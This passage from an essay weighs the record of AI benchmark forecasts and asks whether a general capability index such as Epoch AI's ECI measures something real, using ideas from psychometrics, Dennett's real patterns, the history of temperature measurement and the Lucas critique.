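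Todd's own forecasts, which were more bullish than most, had the same problem. In August 2025 Todd predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models had reached 53% a year earlier. Todd's forecast of METR's time horizon at 80% reliability went better. Todd expected 6 hours by the end of 2026, while most people expected 3 hours, which a model reached in April.

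Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts, both about trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new, faster trend, but the faster trend continued. Todd also thought in percentage points. On an S-curve with a slope of 1, going from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.7 units, nearly as much as the 0.8 units from 10% to 20%, while going from 10% to 12%, also a two-point gain, is only 0.2 units. Someone who expects a fixed number of points a year will therefore predict too little progress when scores are low.

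Neither correction requires a general capability number, since a forecaster can fit an S-curve to one benchmark. But the FrontierMath forecast would still have depended on the choice of starting score, a judgment that matters more here than the formula. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives two starting scores for 2025, 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model and 24% after. The best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. Repeating the 2025 gain on an S-curve gives 96% for the end of 2026 if the gain is measured from 2%, but only 60% if it is measured from 24%.

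Forecasts based on judgment were also sometimes very accurate. In the survey that Epoch AI describes, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. For OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60%, but the result was 72.6%.

Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, allows a rough comparison between the survey and a forecast based on a general measure of capability. The survey's median forecast was a score of 62% by the end of 2025. Pimpale and colleagues used the general measure to forecast 66% for January 2026 with the best available agent program. The result was 82%, so both forecasts were far too low, and they were only 4 percentage points apart.

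Some forecasting questions have no past trend to extend. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. A capability index alone would not have given a better date, because nobody knew what score an AI would need to produce such a proof.

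*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* offers a best guess that extending trends has a better record than intuition alone. Todd's results fit that guess but don't prove it, because they come from a single period of fast progress. Anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have scored well then, whether or not they extended a trend. A proper comparison would test forecasters and formulas on the same questions over several periods, including one of slow progress.

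### The verdict for each job

For extending trends a few months ahead, the evidence modestly favors using a general number. That evidence comes mainly from a backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, which used models from before reasoning models became common. There is no evidence either way for forecasts two or three years ahead. If a benchmark has a long record, a forecaster could reasonably make one forecast from the general number and another from the benchmark's own trend, then treat the difference as a measure of uncertainty.

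The evidence is strongest for linking one benchmark to another. Ruan and colleagues used eight older tests to predict larger models' scores on harder ones, including GPQA, and their predictions were more accurate than those based on training computation. They found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same accuracy as all 47, so a new test can be linked to the old ones by running it on only a few models. Zhu's average of other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in scores on a hidden benchmark. But in all these cases, some models' scores on the new test were already available. Before there are any scores, the forecaster still has to guess the test's difficulty.

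Existing evidence shows that a general number can rank models released years apart, but none of these studies tests whether it can measure the size of the gap between them. Someone could test this by hiding two such models' scores on a benchmark both took, then predicting the difference from their other results. Few benchmarks are suitable, because most saturate before the newer model arrives.

These studies also didn't test whether forecasting several factors works better than forecasting one, which is the comparison that matters most for choosing between one number and several. Pimpale and colleagues forecast later models, but with only one general number at a time. Zhu compared one number with three only on models that already had scores.

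Either a single average or three factors could give better forecasts. In Zhu's test, three factors accounted for an extra 3.7% of the variation in the hidden scores. But a forecaster who uses them has to predict three trends instead of one, each from noisier data. If that adds error exceeding 3.7% of the variation, the single average will give better forecasts, even though the three factors describe today's models better. If companies change which abilities they train for, the three trends may diverge, and the average could then be wrong about every benchmark that depends mainly on one factor.

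Forecasters could test this with few resources. Before the next generation of models comes out, they could choose 20 benchmarks that are far from saturated and publish four predictions for each, one each from the benchmark's own trend, the ECI, several factors and the median of a panel of experts. A year later they would have 80 errors to compare, and they could repeat the exercise to see whether the same method is still the most accurate when the pace of progress changes.

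## Deciding whether the number stands for something real

If forecasters ran that contest for several years and the ECI had the smallest errors, they would have good reason to keep using it, even without knowing whether it measures anything. Philosophers interpret this kind of success in two main ways. An instrumentalist treats the index as a tool for turning old scores into predictions and judges it only by their accuracy. A realist thinks AI models have a general capability that causes their scores, and that the index estimates it. The pragmatic argument is usually instrumentalist, because it justifies the index by its usefulness.

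### Judging a number by its predictions

The economist Milton Friedman defended this attitude in 1953 using the law of falling bodies. The distance an object falls in t seconds is ½gt², but only in a vacuum. The formula still works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof, where the air pressure is 15 pounds per square inch, but it fails badly for a feather. Nobody can tell from the pressure alone whether 15 pounds is close enough to zero. People have to drop things and compare the formula's errors with those of a rival formula, then consider how much effort the rival takes to use.

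Friedman also thought that a hypothesis includes a statement of where its formula works. Someone who defends the ECI in this way should therefore explain to forecasters when it predicts well, as well as show them a record of past successes.

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, set out how much an instrumentalist can claim. An intervening variable only summarizes a law. A wire's electrical resistance, for example, is the relation between its voltage and current, so the resistance exists if the law holds. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, has "surplus meaning" because people also suppose that electrons are things in the world, which could be false even if every law that electrons explain is true.

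If ECI is an intervening variable, a score of 160 means only that a model gets certain scores on benchmarks of certain difficulties. Anyone can check whether the formula fits those scores. But a forecaster needs a further reason to expect the number to predict scores on a new kind of test, just as an engineer would need a further reason to infer a wire's strength from its resistance.

### Treating capability as a cause

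*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that models like the ECI's are hard to justify unless the latent variable is real. One reason it gives is that an estimate can be wrong only if there is a right answer. It quotes the psychologist Samuel Messick: "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist." This applies to the ECI because Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each model's capability. An instrumentalist could answer that the interval is a prediction of what the index would be after many more tests, which works as long as somebody specifies which tests.

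Another argument, which is harder to answer, is that if capability is only a weighted total of scores, each set of tests defines its own quantity. A model tested only on MMLU and GSM8K would then have no quantity in common with one tested only on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, yet comparing such models is one of the main reasons for having an index.

Borsboom and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of statistical model by the direction of cause. In a reflective model, the hidden quantity causes the measurements. For example, a dominant personality leads someone to agree that they would make a good military leader. In a formative model, the measurements make up the quantity. A pay raise increases a person's socioeconomic status, but higher status doesn't cause the raise. The ECI's formula is reflective because it predicts scores from capability. *The Concept of Validity* (2004), by the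 same three psychologists, defines validity by the reflective direction of cause. A test is valid if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the results.

A model's good fit to the data doesn't show that its number stands for something real. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration that people tossing coins produce results that perfectly fit a standard model from item response theory, if heads counts as a correct answer, even though nobody has a coin-tossing ability. They also point out that a personality model with five continuous traits implies the same correlations as one with six distinct types of people.

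Even a real latent variable might explain only why people differ from one another, and not describe anything that happens inside one person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that this objection shows how strong the assumptions behind these models are. For forecasters, this means that even if Fable 5.2 outscores GPT-5 because it is more capable, which is a claim about differences between models, it doesn't follow that more training would raise a given model's capability, and so all its scores.

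Psychologists mostly can't test the connection, because they would have to ask a person the same question many times and wipe the person's memory after each answer. AI researchers routinely do the equivalent with models, which can start afresh every time. They can also train two copies of one model differently, so they could test the connection that psychologists have had to assume.

### Patterns that are real enough

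In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) takes a position between the two. His example is a grid of 900 black and white dots that forms five black bars, with some dots the wrong color. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer, unless there are too many exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list.

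Ho and colleagues' scale passes this test. They described 1,324 scores with 253 freely fitted numbers, which accounted for 86.4% of the variation. The remaining errors are about 37% as large as the original spread. If the errors follow a bell curve, storing them instead of the scores saves about 1.4 bits per score, or 1,900 bits in total. Storing the 253 numbers at seven bits each, enough for 128 different values, takes about 1,770 bits. At that precision, the scale shortens the description by only about 130 bits.

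On this view, a pattern doesn't need a single orderly process behind it. Dennett produces nearly the same bars in two ways, once by printing bars and adding noise, and once by scattering dots around five centers and sharpening the edges. He thinks it can be reasonable to ignore the difference and use the simpler description.

Dennett also accepts that two patterns in the same data can be equally real and lead to different predictions. Pretraining loss and a benchmark index rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders, but both could be real in this sense. The choice between them would then depend on the forecaster's purpose. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, in which a short program must be able to translate the state of the physical system into the pattern.

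### One factor without one cause

Realists about general capability usually cite the strong first factor in benchmark scores as evidence that it is real. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi criticizes the same inference about human intelligence. Whenever all the tests correlate positively, Shalizi explains, factor analysis must produce a general factor to which every test contributes. Shalizi generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests a thousand times, and one factor described 47% of the variance on average. With six tests, the average was 43%. A large share across dozens of benchmarks is more impressive, but it still indicates only that the correlations are strong.

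The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s how such correlations could arise without a common cause. Suppose there are 100 independent skills. One test uses a random 81 of them, another uses a random 64, and each score is the sum of the skills used. The tests will have about 52 skills in common, and their correlation is

52 / √(81 × 64) = 0.72.

A single factor with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would produce the same correlation. The correlations match because each loading is the square root of the share of all skills that the test uses, 0.81 for the first test and 0.64 for the second. Any number of tests built this way will, on average, have the correlations that one factor predicts.

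Shalizi simulated 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities. Each test used between 232 and 882 of them, and only three abilities were common to all 11 tests. One factor described 48% of the variance in scores, and the data passed a standard check of whether one factor was enough. Over a thousand repetitions, one factor described an average of 29% of the variance.

Something similar could be true of AI models. A physics question may require reading, algebra, recall and following formatting instructions, and a programming question requires several of the same skills. But sampling has problems as a theory of human intelligence. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three that other psychologists raised: some very narrow tests correlate strongly with the general factor, some pairs of similar tests correlate less than pairs of dissimilar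 ones, and brain damage can remove one ability while sparing the rest. AI researchers could test for the last of these by disabling parts of a model and seeing which scores fall.

van der Maas and colleagues propose another explanation, in which abilities help each other grow. They borrowed the equations from biologists who study species that benefit one another. For two abilities, the growth of the first is

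dx₁/dt = a₁x₁(1 − x₁/K₁) + a₁Mx₁x₂/K₁,

where x₁ and x₂ are the levels of the abilities, a₁ sets the speed of growth, K₁ is the level that the first ability would reach alone, and M is how much the second ability helps. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂, and the second ability follows the same rule.

If M, the strength with which two abilities help each other, is 0.5 and each ability would reach 3 alone, both reach 6 together. Suppose people differ in K₁ and K₂, the levels the abilities would reach alone, independently and by similar amounts. The final levels then have a correlation of 2M/(1 + M²), or 0.8, although the equations contain nothing like general intelligence. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities that helped each other slightly. The correlations were close to 0.5 and one factor fitted well, as it did when they simulated a common cause instead. In some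 cases, the two kinds of model are statistically equivalent, so no analysis of the correlations can tell them apart.

A language model that reads better might learn more algebra from the same textbook, and the algebra might help it write code. Two models could then get the same overall score for different reasons.

As Shalizi acknowledges, this doesn't prove that there is no common cause. It also doesn't make the first factor useless. Shalizi suggests that a score combining intelligence, physical fitness and good looks might predict success in life better than IQ does. Such a score could be good for forecasting even though it would be silly to treat it as a single property of a person.

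### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI asks the same question about its own index. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a company that improves it makes its model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and scores rise together because customers want models that do many things and companies pay to improve each one.

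The explanations from psychology fall between these two possibilities. The four make different predictions about what happens if a company trains a model only on mathematics.

| Explanation of the first factor | Effect on coding |
|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Improves along with mathematics |
| Overlapping skills | Improves where it uses the same skills |
| Mutual reinforcement | Improves partly, with help from better mathematics |
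| Separate abilities that companies pay for | No change |

In the example with two abilities, raising K₁ from 3 to 6 takes the first ability from 6 to 10 and the second from 6 to 8. So a company's model could improve a good deal at coding without being trained for it, even if no general ability exists.

The history of AI has examples of both worlds. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was better than any human player and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they overtook specialized programs at many language tasks. For recent models, Epoch AI sees weak evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its analysis, on which Claude models stand out. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums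 that companies spend on specialized training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, though companies might be buying this data because it also improves the models at other tasks.

Results from 2026 point the same way but don't settle the matter. GPT-6 Astra scores six points higher on Epoch AI's mathematics index than on its software index, but its overall score is 16 points above GPT-5's, so most of the progress was common to both fields. However, OpenAI trains its models for both, so it would have got this result whether or not the number stands for something real. In Epoch AI's trial of its own staff's tasks, the best models were weakest at open-ended work, despite their progress in mathematics and programming. This looks like limited transfer, but the open-ended tasks might just be harder on the same scale.

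A training experiment would be much better evidence. A company could take two copies of a model, give one of them extra training in mathematics alone, and compare the copies on coding, translation and office work. It would have to repeat this with other subjects, model sizes and training methods, because gains might carry over to other tasks less in a small model than in a large one, and might also depend on the training method.

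Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure models haven't seen its questions, and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. This is harder for outsiders, who don't know what was in the training data and so can't be sure what is unusual for a model. The benchmarks they hear about may also be a biased sample, since a test attracts attention when leading models do badly on it.

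In the deep world, a forecaster should expect models to get better at work that nobody had trained them to do. Progress could still be broad in the contingent world, but companies would have to pay for every improvement, and a fall in investment would slow progress on every benchmark.

### How temperature became a measured quantity

People used temperature scales for a long time before they knew what the numbers meant. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* describes how scientists turned a convenient scale into a measure of a physical quantity.

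The earliest temperature instruments showed only that one thing was hotter than another. To make a numbered scale, scientists needed something that always happened at the same temperature, and they had to find it before they had a reliable thermometer. Boiling water was an awkward choice, because its temperature varies with the air pressure and even with the vessel. The temperature of the steam turned out to be steadier.

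They also had to choose a fluid. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50°C, the alcohol one reads about 44°C and the water one about 26°C. Checking whether mercury expands evenly requires a thermometer that people already trust. Forecasters have the same difficulty deciding whether ten ECI points always represent the same gain.

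In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without a theory of heat. He required thermometers of the same type to agree, assuming that an object can't have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely. This was a good reason to prefer air, though it didn't prove that air expands evenly.

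The theory came from William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. An ideal heat engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives off heat Q₂ at a lower temperature T₂. Kelvin defined temperature so that

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

If the engine takes in 400 joules and gives off 300, the two temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3, whatever fluid the engine contains. Scientists could then measure how far real gas thermometers departed from this definition and correct them.

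AI researchers have good fixed points because anyone who keeps a copy of a model can rerun it unchanged. They can also imitate Regnault by calculating an index from two separate sets of benchmarks and comparing the results. A test of Zhu's price index came close to this check. Leaving out some of the linking benchmarks changed the distances between models but barely changed their ranking. The ranking was therefore consistent, like the readings of air thermometers, but the distances varied with the benchmarks used, much as the readings of mercury thermometers varied with the type of glass.

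AI researchers have no equivalent of the heat engine, which connects temperature to quantities that scientists can measure independently. Scaling laws for pretraining loss come closest, but models with equal losses can have very different benchmark scores. An instrumentalist can fairly reply that brewers and doctors found thermometers useful long before Kelvin defined temperature in terms of heat engines. But brewers and doctors mostly measured temperatures within a familiar range, while forecasters want to know about models more capable than any yet tested.

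### When companies change how they train

In the 1960s many economists believed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation, because one had tended to fall when the other rose. In the 1970s both rose. The economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 that the old pattern had depended on what workers and firms expected, and that they changed their expectations when governments changed their policies. The general point, known as the Lucas critique, is that forecasts based on a fitted relationship can fail when the behavior that produced it changes.

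Companies' training choices play the same part in AI. Suppose a company divides its training budget equally between mathematics and coding, and each ability rises by 2 levels a year. Then it spends 10% on mathematics and 90% on coding. If the abilities are separate and gains are proportional to spending, mathematics will rise by 0.4 levels a year and coding by 3.6. If both depend on one ability that any training improves equally, both will still rise by 2 levels a year.

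| Gain next year | Forecast from the index | One ability | Separate abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Coding | 2 | 2 | 3.6 |

The index stays exactly on trend in both cases, so a forecaster who checked only the index would have no warning that it had stopped predicting mathematics.

Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified failed in a similar way. Newer models no longer needed elaborate agent programs, which changed the relationship between Elo ratings and benchmark scores.

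An instrumentalist can fairly reply that believing in a real common cause wouldn't have protected the forecast, since a real ability can also start to grow faster or affect scores differently. When reasoning models appeared in 2024, the pace of progress changed, and a realist who extended the old trend would have been as wrong as anyone else who did. Lucas's remedy was to model how people make decisions, which no capability index does, whether or not capability is real.

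The instrumentalist can also treat a change in training as one of Friedman's conditions. A forecaster could record how each generation of models was trained and check whether the index still predicts well after each change. Ruan and colleagues' formulas held up fairly well on later models. If a new model's mathematics and coding scores differ from what its index predicts, the forecaster can widen the intervals or switch to separate indices without deciding what capability really is.

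But such a record covers only changes that have already happened. A government that wants to know what a limit on training would do needs a forecast before any company has responded, when there are no new errors to examine. The forecaster then has to make an assumption about whether training a model in one field improves it in others. The experiment with two copies of a model would test that assumption directly, and an instrumentalist would need the result as much as a realist would.
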